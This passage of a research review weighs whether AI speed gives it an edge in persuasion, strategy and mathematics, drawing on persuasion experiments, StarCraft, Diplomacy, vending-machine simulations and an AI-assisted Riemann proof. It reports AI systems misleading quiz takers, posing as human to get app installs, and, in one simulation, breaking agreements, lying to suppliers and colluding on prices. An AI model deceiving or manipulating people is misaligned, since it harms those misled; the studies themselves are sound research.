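|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 tournament conversations | £24 an hour, bonuses, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Three weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research | £30 an hour, bonuses, prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
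| 19 professional canvassers | One week's notice | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed over four rounds. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals that everyone argued for. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes. The researchers also tied the bonuses of the debaters and tournament winners to the AI's performance. Someone exactly as persuasive as the AI would have earned £15 per conversation, but the two groups averaged between £8 and £9.

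The AI's lead held on all ten proposals. Among participants who began opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group. When the researchers estimated the effect of each layperson and debater separately, none exceeded the AI's average.

### Slowing the AI down

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw which of their earlier conversations had changed people's minds, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their messages grew 19% longer, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI still led them by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before the coaching, with each lead measured within a single experiment.

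The researchers then tested whether this lead came from speed. In the first experiment, debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds to do it, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. So they gave some participants an AI with two handicaps. Software held back each reply for a varying time that averaged 92 seconds, and the researchers told the models to write about 51 words. The models followed this second instruction only loosely, so the researchers corrected the target every day:

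new target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

*E* is the intended average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of planned conversations already finished. For example, if a model had averaged 61 words by the halfway point, its new target would be (51 − 30.5) / 0.5 = 41 words, which would bring its final average back to 51.

| Persuader in the second experiment | Words per message | Seconds per message | Turns per conversation | Points behind the full-speed AI |
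|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Full-speed AI | 294 | Under 1 | 6.5 | – |

The slowed AI did as well as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). The debaters' result is a little more impressive because they sent fewer messages than the AI did.

Hackenburg and colleagues limited pace and message length together, so we can't tell from their test how much each contributed. To separate the two effects, they would need one AI that sends long messages slowly and another that sends short ones immediately. In practice, a persuader who wants to write long messages has to write fast, because at the debaters' rate a 294-word message would take more than eight and a half minutes, and six of them would take most of an hour.

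Writing even faster would add very little. At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, a participant needs about 74 seconds to read 294 words, so reading speed already limits the pace of the conversation. A model that wrote ten times faster could talk with more people at once, but it would not persuade each of them better unless it used the saved time to think of better arguments.

The experiment counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, at least for written persuasion. They considered only fast calculation and fast reactions, but the AI's advantage here came from how much it could write in the time available. The result fits better with their other argument, that people are near the limit of how well anyone can do a task. When pace and length were similar, leading AI models argued no better than well-coached debaters, although, as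 in forecasting, a tie doesn't show that either side has reached the limit.

### The number of factual claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think a faster writer persuades more people because it can fit more facts into a conversation. Their software counted about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation from the full-speed AI and 12 from the slowed one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and people was small enough to be due to chance.

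Participants' ratings are consistent with this explanation. On a 100-point scale, they rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower than the full-speed AI for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. The difference was only about half as large for how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed talking to it.

True claims didn't persuade people noticeably better than false ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. A reader can't check 37 claims in 14 minutes, so a fast writer may gain an advantage partly by giving readers too little time to doubt what they read.

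Still, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, so they must have ended up making between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and persuaded people no better, so the debaters must have persuaded people more with each claim or made up for the difference in some other way. The researchers also didn't randomly assign how many claims persuaders made, so those who made more may have been better in other ways.

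The explanation also seems to work for opinions but not for actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. Compared with a neutral chat, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The second experiment compared eight sets of instructions for the AI. Telling it to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. If facts matter less when the goal is to make people act, producing them quickly may matter less too. Nobody has tested this directly, as the petition experiments included neither a slowed AI nor human persuaders.

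### A persuader with an AI assistant

The debaters and canvassers were trained, but they worked alone and without an AI to help them during the conversation, so the experiments didn't include the tool-using teams that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep people from pasting in AI-written text. People also couldn't type while waiting for a reply. These rules kept the comparison clean but made the human persuaders slower than they would be at work, where a canvasser can prepare answers in advance and paste them in.

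An AI assistant would probably have closed much of the gap. A debater who only read a 294-word AI draft and pressed "send" would need about 74 seconds, less than the debaters took to write 54 words of their own. Replies would then arrive nearly as fast as the reader could use them, but the debater would add very little. Including debaters would be worthwhile only if they sometimes improved the drafts, perhaps by noticing that a participant was getting annoyed, and only an experiment could show whether they do.

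Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed people from inside romance-scam compounds in Southeast Asia for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Workers in these compounds, many of them victims of trafficking, befriend strangers online and lead them into fake investments. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages or draft replies. None described a scam that AI carried out from start to finish. They said forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the AI, and that managers left the final step of taking the money to their most experienced people.

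An AI working alone can hold thousands of conversations at once, which a person can't do even with an AI assistant. How much this advantage matters depends on whether thousands of people want to talk to it. The participants in these experiments were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that a 14-minute conversation about policy would be hard to arrange outside such experiments.

### Persuading people against their own interest

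The first three experiments don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction, because people give up nothing when they change their minds about a policy. The fourth comes slightly closer because participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1).

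Narayanan and Kapoor had already excluded charitable giving as a test, and a few pence is a very small sacrifice anyway. Nobody repeated the donation experiment with a slowed AI, so we don't know whether fast writing contributed to the result.

Most fraud works by misleading people about their own interest, and experimenters can imitate it with small sums. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a partner tried to steer them towards a particular answer, which was wrong about half the time. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. When the partner argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a person. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, those whom Claude tried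 to mislead got 15.1 percentage points fewer answers right, roughly twice the 7.8-point drop among those whom a person tried to mislead.

This is the closest to a direct test of the prediction, and AI outperformed the human partners. But those partners were online workers without special training, and the quiz takers lost only small amounts. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with the human partners' 14, so the extra text may explain some of its lead. The lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each question after that, mainly because people grew warier after Claude had argued for wrong answers.

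Whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser depends on how soon they see the results of its advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave students reasoning problems and an AI adviser. Students who saw the correct answer after each conversation soon learned to resist an adviser that was always wrong, and followed it 21% of the time. Those who never saw the correct answers followed it 48% of the time. The students had nothing at stake, but a saver who takes bad pension advice is in a similar position to the second group, because they may not find out for twenty years.

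Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment modelled on romance scams. In it, 22 volunteers spent a week messaging two partners they believed were human, though one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Roughly ten volunteers (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the person. Fast writing can't explain the difference, because the researchers kept the AI's messages short and delayed them by minutes to make it seem human. Volunteers described the AI as attentive and a good listener.

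The sample was tiny, the human partners had received only six hours of training, and the two partners recommended different apps. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over one's savings.

In larger studies, AI has been less consistent at getting people to commit money. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, compared conversations with Gemini 3 Pro to on-screen cards that favoured one choice. The conversations made people significantly more willing to risk a small bonus on an investment, but not to donate one to a political cause or spend one on a food supplement. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found a large effect on shopping. When an AI promoted sponsored books,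 61% of people chose one, compared with the 20% expected if they had picked at random. However, a reader may enjoy the sponsored book just as much as another.

Researchers can't ethically trick people into ruinous decisions, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, so nobody is likely to test the prediction directly with large losses. Better evidence would have to come from real crime, such as records showing whether victims lose more money to gangs that automate their conversations.

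### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk by nearly three-quarters, to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). The researchers also offered the charity participants a new £1 bonus. This time, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

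More of the persuasive effect remains after shorter periods. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier set of British experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was still measurable after two weeks, though the study measured this in only about 50 people.

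This fading matters a lot in an election campaign, where a conversation in spring may have little effect by autumn, but much less in fraud, because a victim who has second thoughts the next morning has already sent the money.

### Speaking instead of typing

At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, the AI's average message of 294 words would take about two minutes to say, and many listeners would interrupt. A person can speak just as fast, so most of the AI's advantage in writing should disappear in speech. The AI might keep some of that advantage by recalling facts without pausing.

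No study has yet repeated the contest between AI and expert persuaders using speech. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with an AI about feminism, and found that even an AI not told to take a side moved opinions in favour of feminism. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), spoken AI arguments changed people's views more than a neutral conversation did, but the test had only 24 participants, who could also read a transcript. Both studies suggest that AI can persuade people by voice, but neither shows whether it does so better than a person.

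Debt collection offers a way to compare AI with human callers when the request costs the listener money. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both between 2021 and 2023. The lender left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to the AI and passed larger ones to people within six days, so the researchers could compare debts just below and just above 300 yuan. The AI had recovered 9 percentage points less of the overdue money than people had after a month, and about 5 points less after a year.

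The AI called borrowers almost twice a day for the whole year, long after the human callers had started calling less often, and Choi and colleagues think this may have helped it catch up. Its main weakness seems to have been the conversations themselves. In a separate experiment with larger debts, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise repayment to the AI than to a human in the first call they answered, and those who did promise the AI were less likely to keep their word.

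These callers followed scripts in an obviously artificial voice, so we can learn little from them about the models of 2026. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* describes two other field experiments in loan collection, in which the AI did not reveal that it was an AI. It collected 49% to 94% more than human workers when the emotion it displayed suited the situation. Repaying a debt is also not clearly against a borrower's interest, since it stops late fees and protects their credit record.

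## Whether speed helps in strategy, where results come late

Strategy here means choosing a course of action over months or years among people who respond to it. A faster thinker can compare more plans before acting, but can't see the results any sooner. A fundraiser on a doorstep learns within minutes whether the pitch worked, while a furniture maker who opens a factory abroad may wait five years to find out whether it was a good idea. By then, rivals will have cut their prices and the government may have changed the tariffs.

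### The AI adviser and the AI chief executive

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that extra information-processing helps most with short-term goals. They count a goal as short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a design for a bridge or a piece of software. A plan to maximize a company's value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

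Barak and Edelman base their argument on the limits of prediction. A sophisticated model forecasts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule of thumb, but its lead shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, until both do equally badly. The two authors expect the same in business and politics, where many unpredictable people affect one another. They therefore doubt the value of "three-dimensional chess", meaning plans built from long chains of moves and countermoves.

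Plans that depend on many predictions in a row coming true are fragile. If a plan depends on ten predictions, each with a 90% chance of being right, it succeeds 35% of the time. A better planner whose predictions each have a 95% chance would succeed 60% of the time. With fifty predictions, the figures fall to 0.5% and 8%, and neither planner should rely on the plan.

Barak and Edelman imagine two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. The advisers make proposals that a person can check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The AI chief executive might choose a strategy that nobody can explain briefly, like a chess move that sacrifices the queen for a gain many moves later, and the board would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman expect the AI-run company to have little advantage, if any. Like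 Narayanan and Kapoor, they compare AI with people who have AI tools.

Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests of cognitive ability, where the average is 5. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 6.7, about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored 7.4 but earned a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if handling information quickly were the key to leadership, companies would pick leaders from the top 0.1% of such scores.

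A reader commenting on *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* pointed out that this doesn't follow. A company that also wants charm, stamina and experience will usually have to accept a lower test score. Suppose companies hire the most suitable person in every thousand, and test scores have a correlation of *r* with suitability. If both follow a bell curve, the people hired will average 3.37 × *r* standard deviations above the mean on the test. The Swedish figure of 0.85 would then imply a modest positive correlation of about 0.25. In the Swedish data, chief executives' scores also rise with company size, from 5.8 at companies with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 at those with at least 250.

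None of these men thought ten times faster than the others, so we can't learn much from the scores about a mind that did. Another commenter observed that the argument seems to assume that people are already nearly perfect strategists, the same assumption Alexander attacked in forecasting.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, objected to the argument from chaos. Weather varies around a stable average, but wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries, so a planner can aim to accumulate them without predicting every event. Barak replied that a simple rule describes most of such a trend, and that the rest is noise. A simple rule may predict the growth of a whole economy quite well, but a company can't learn from it how to grow faster than its rivals.

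A fast planner can plan two steps, see what happens, and plan again before its rivals revise their plans. This lets it benefit from speed without predicting far ahead, but only when events give it new information.

### StarCraft with a limit on speed

Games let researchers control how fast a player acts and see the result the same day. *StarCraft II* is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. A game lasts about ten minutes, and players take thousands of actions without seeing most of what their opponent is doing.

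In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professional players. Many observers complained that it had won by controlling its units faster and more accurately than any person could. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, judged the complaint mostly correct, though the advantage was hard to measure.

DeepMind then built a version of AlphaStar with stricter limits. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain that the game was designed for human hands and reflexes, so a player without those limits is in effect playing a different game. The new version could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It saw the map through a movable camera, as people do, and took about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw. It also chose in advance when to look again,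 on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could react late to a surprise.

Even with these limits, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official European server. On average, it made slightly more effective actions per minute than its human opponents, but its peak rate was far lower than theirs. The comparison isn't exact, because a computer can carry out unrelated actions in quick succession with a precision that people lack.

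The researchers also trained agents under different limits and rated them in games against other programs. The tests used a simplified setup with one map and one type of match.

| Maximum rate of action, relative to AlphaStar's | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

An agent needs some speed to play at all, but halving AlphaStar's speed limit lowered its rating by only four points. Removing the limit lowered the rating by 148 points, which means the limited agent would be expected to score about 70% in a match between them. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents spent their training perfecting small fights instead of learning varied strategies. Each agent was trained at the same speed setting it was tested at, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an already trained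 agent were allowed to act faster.

Knowledge of how people play mattered much more than speed. An agent that learned without any human games reached a rating of only 149. Vinyals and colleagues report that no earlier StarCraft program had beaten even strong amateurs, though some made tens of thousands of actions a minute.

AlphaStar therefore owed its rank mostly to good decisions made at roughly human speed. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that fast reactions matter little, but it counts against the idea that people with normal reflexes are safe from defeat. Fast computers still mattered in training. Each learning agent played 16,000 games at once for 44 days, or about 1,900 years of practice if the games ran at normal speed.

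People had much less chance to study AlphaStar. It played under anonymous accounts, so its rank doesn't show how it would fare against opponents who faced it repeatedly. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the professionals it beat in 2018, said in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) that he could still see some of its weaknesses.

### Negotiating in Diplomacy

In StarCraft, one player's gain is the other's loss. Most strategy outside games also involves allies, as does the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for territory in Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

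Meta's program Cicero joined an online Diplomacy league in 2022 without telling the other players that it was an AI. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that it averaged a score of 25.8% over 40 games, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game.

Cicero couldn't learn to do this just by playing against itself. In a two-player game with opposed interests, such as chess, enough self-play can produce a strategy that no opponent beats on average. But allies have to understand each other, and programs that train only together may settle on habits that make no sense to people. Bakhtin and colleagues had found that a program trained through self-play on Diplomacy without messages was superhuman in the two-player version but played badly with several humans.

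They dealt with this by rewarding Cicero's planner for staying close to human behaviour. In simplified form, the planner looked for the way of playing with the highest value of

*U* = *u* − λ*D*

where *u* is the expected result and *D* measures how far the play departs from what people usually do. A large λ keeps the planner close to human habits, and a small one lets it pursue better results in stranger ways.

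Later tests showed that Cicero was much better at moving its pieces than at persuading people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good.

In these games, each copy of Cicero sent about 205 messages, nearly twice as many as each human. Cicero and the humans both tried to change another player's plans in around 8% of their messages. When the other player was human, people succeeded in 21.1% of these attempts and Cicero in 10.9%. Wongkamjan and colleagues identified the attempts with software that missed some and miscounted others, but the gap is large. Cicero sent more messages but succeeded less often per attempt, whereas the AI persuaders of 2026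 outperformed debaters largely because they could write more. Cicero's language model was tiny compared with theirs, and its human opponents knew that machines were playing.

Communication made little difference to how well Cicero did against copies of itself. In another 180 games, played without humans, the best form of communication gained it 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count towards victory), with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8 centres.

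Nobody has repeated these games with a slowed Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues used five-minute negotiation rounds, which left people little time to think or write to six rivals, and expected longer rounds to be harder for Cicero because people would negotiate in more detail.

### Running a shop for a year

Business simulations come closer to testing strategy over months. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, designed one in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers by email and pays daily fees. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, which added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

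In the first version, every model had runs that went badly wrong. According to The Decoder, agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into loops of irrelevant activity from which they rarely recovered. An agent might believe a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, and then fail to sell products it didn't have. Faster thinking wouldn't help with such a mistake, because the agent would only act on its false belief sooner.

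Newer models do better. In a test reported in summer 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on the same street and could email each other under false names. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than either rival, and lied to suppliers.

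Models still seem to have a lot of room to improve. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* gives a benchmark of $63,000 for the ordinary version of the test, without these rivals. It calls this a human baseline, but the figure is probably an estimate of what good play could earn, not a person's actual result. The article puts the best models of early 2026 at just over $7,000 and attributes the shortfall to poor negotiation, careless choice of suppliers and failure to stick to a strategy.

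These runs also show how much time a simulation can save. According to the same article, a simulated year takes 60 to 100 million tokens of output. Claude Opus 5.5 can write that much in one to two weeks, so an agent could rehearse roughly 30 to 50 years of business in one real year, or far more with copies running in parallel.

Cheating a simulated supplier has no consequences after the last day of the test. A real supplier might warn other suppliers or sue, and price-fixing between competitors is illegal in most countries. A model that practised for 50 simulated years could become very good at strategies that would soon ruin a real shop.

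AI managers have done worse in real shops. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in a San Francisco office. It lost money at first, partly because of a badly judged discount scheme, according to IntuitionLabs. Andon Labs has since moved on to cafés, stores and radio stations. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026) describes turning the records of these businesses into tests that other models can repeat. Such tests should contain more of the surprises that a designer wouldn't think of, but the records don't show how customers would have reacted to prices the shop never charged.

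### Advice to business owners

A field experiment with real businesses can include both a human decision-maker and slow feedback. In one experiment, first reported in 2023, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some Kenyan small-business owners an adviser built on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp, and gave a control group an ordinary business guide. The researchers compared the two groups' revenues and profits over the following months.

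On average, the AI adviser made no detectable difference. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The struggling owners tended to ask for advice on harder problems.

The adviser answered within seconds, so the struggling owners had no shortage of advice. They still had to judge which suggestions suited their shops, and a wrong choice could take weeks to show up in the takings. Current models would probably give better advice than GPT-4 did, but the experiment still raises a difficulty for Barak and Edelman's human chief executive, who is supposed to recognize good advice from an AI.

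### Rehearsing against unrealistic opponents

Governments rehearse wars and diplomatic crises because they can't repeat the real ones. Language models could play through thousands of simulated crises in the time officials need for one. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models each play all eight countries in an invented world. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. But every opponent was a copy of the same model, so the results are weak evidence of how a human government would respond.

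Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to AI models and to more than 200 national security experts. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but differed in important details and could be more aggressive. A general who rehearsed only against the models might therefore prepare for an enemy who behaves differently from the real one.

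Running more simulations doesn't correct an error that they all share, just as averaging forecasts from copies of one model doesn't. Suppose a café is deciding whether to raise its prices. The increase would actually lose it $2,000 a year, because regular customers would resent paying more. The simulator leaves out this resentment, so its runs predict an average gain of $1,000, with a standard deviation of $10,000. If the café relies on the average of 25 runs, it has about a 69% chance of making the wrong choice. If a faster computer lets it do 10,000 runs, it is practically certain to choose wrongly, and the owner will be more confident in the choice.

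This is why simulation worked well for AlphaStar but may work badly for a café. AlphaStar practised in the same game it later played against people, so its simulator had the right rules, and it learned from human games what opponents were likely to do. A café's simulator relies on guesses about how customers will behave. The owner could improve those guesses by raising one price for a month and seeing who stops coming. A company with 500 cafés could try ten prices in the same month and would learn far more from its simulator than a single café could, even if both used the same AI. But neither could find out in a month whether a rival will open across the road next year.

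## How much of valuable work is well specified

A café owner may wait a year to learn whether a plan worked, but a mathematician with the right software can check a proof within minutes. AI has advanced fastest on tasks like proving theorems, which Kapoor and colleagues call verifiable. Tasks with exact goals can still matter a great deal, even when they are a small part of a larger system. For example, a burglar who can open any lock doesn't need to understand banking to rob a bank.

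Many valuable problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Drawing up a hospital rota for 200 nurses by hand may take days, but a computer can instantly confirm that every shift has enough nurses and nobody works two nights in a row. Packing lorries, planning delivery routes and laying out the wires on a computer chip are similar.

### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so the two numbers are 2*k* and 2*m*. Their sum is 2(*k* + *m*), which is also twice a whole number. In Lean, the writer must use an exact definition of "even" and justify taking the 2 outside the brackets. A small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. If the writer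 types 2(*k* × *m*) by mistake, Lean rejects the proof and marks where it fails.

An AI can correct a mistake and try again thousands of times without asking anyone for help. A human referee may need months to read a long proof and can still miss an error.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about the spacing of prime numbers. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any number *x*, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is never off by much more than √*x*.

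The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line every second without stopping would need more than six months. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent program checked the proof in under 28 minutes.

The people who develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why they had full confidence in it. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Two of these programs have been formally proven never to accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound.

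They also had to check that Alpöge had proved the right statement. Someone who leaves a condition out of a conjecture may end up with a valid proof of a useless theorem, and the kernel will accept it. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge couldn't word the Riemann hypothesis to suit his proof, because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts had vetted. Two separate tools confirmed that his theorem matched that statement exactly.

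Most open problems don't have such a statement yet. Left to Solve, a website that invites people to set their AI agents to work on open problems, lists 57,410 problems, but only 1,939 are available in Lean. A person also has to decide what some problems mean. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who collects Paul Erdős's problems, worked out the most sensible version of those that Erdős had worded unclearly (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

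### Hundreds of problems at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model worked on about 4,000 open problems and that the manuscripts cover 372 of them, or 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

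About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three results and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for advanced mathematics. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

One of the results was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits the error in the count of primes below *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8). For primes below 10^24, this allows an error of about 10^21, while the full hypothesis allows only about 10^12. Alpöge released his proof of the full hypothesis six weeks later.

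djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and 16 times the rate of the best earlier year, when mathematicians resolved four. Some of the recent solutions came from AI alone and others from people who relied heavily on it. AI wasn't succeeding mainly by hunting for counterexamples, which is the part of mathematics most like trying keys in a lock. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

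These are many different problems, and the best mathematicians had worked on some for decades. "Narrow" poorly describes an ability that covers so much of a field, even if every problem in it has an exact answer.

### Long computations and single prompts

Speed explains only part of this success. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to Leech and colleagues, each result took about three hours of computing, which they convert very roughly to 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000.

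An ordinary typist would need 250 to 5,000 hours to type that much, or six weeks to two and a half years of full-time work. Typing is a crude stand-in for thinking, but mathematicians have often spent longer than that on one famous problem. So a person could have given a typical result in the set as much thought as it needed.

Speed made more difference to the number of results. If the failed attempts were as long as the successful ones, one person would need at least 500 years to type all 4,000 attempts. A system that fails 91% of the time is still very useful when attempts are this quick and a computer can pick out many of the good ones.

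The failures add to the cost. If they cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent about $1,000 to $11,000 on each problem in the set. Willison (2026) made a similar point about ten results that OpenAI released in the summer. Those results cost under $2,000 each, but OpenAI didn't say how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

The models have also become much better at mathematics. In mid-2025 they already wrote dozens of tokens a second, but djbinder recalls that their most celebrated achievement then was matching the world's best school pupils at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a reaction from the mathematician Roman Sauer, who recognized one of his own techniques in the solutions to two completely unrelated problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative". Even with unlimited time, a person might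 never have thought to use the technique there.

Some results took much more computation. OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for the weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues suspect that this result took far more than three hours of computing. They also mention earlier work by swarms of 10,000 agents. According to Willison, Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens searching for weaknesses in cryptography.

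The proof of the full hypothesis combined human guidance with fast writing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". At ten seconds a line, a full-time typist would need more than 23 years to type its 17 million lines. But much of that length was unnecessary. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms a 76,000-line version, posted five days after the first, which the same typist could finish in about five weeks.

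### Proofs that nobody understands

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were using famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they accept that AI can solve major problems but say that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

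第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the declaration, gives more of the reasoning. Solving an important problem usually means finding a new idea, which other mathematicians then discuss and simplify until it is clear enough for a textbook. This can take decades. The medallists fear that companies rush out answers before anyone has worked out what is new in them, and that students will lose the problems they learn from.

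A proof was a good proxy for understanding as long as people wrote the proofs, because whoever found one had to understand at least most of it. But two days after the release of Alpöge's proof, KIberblick noted that nobody had yet understood it, although the Lean community had already certified it.

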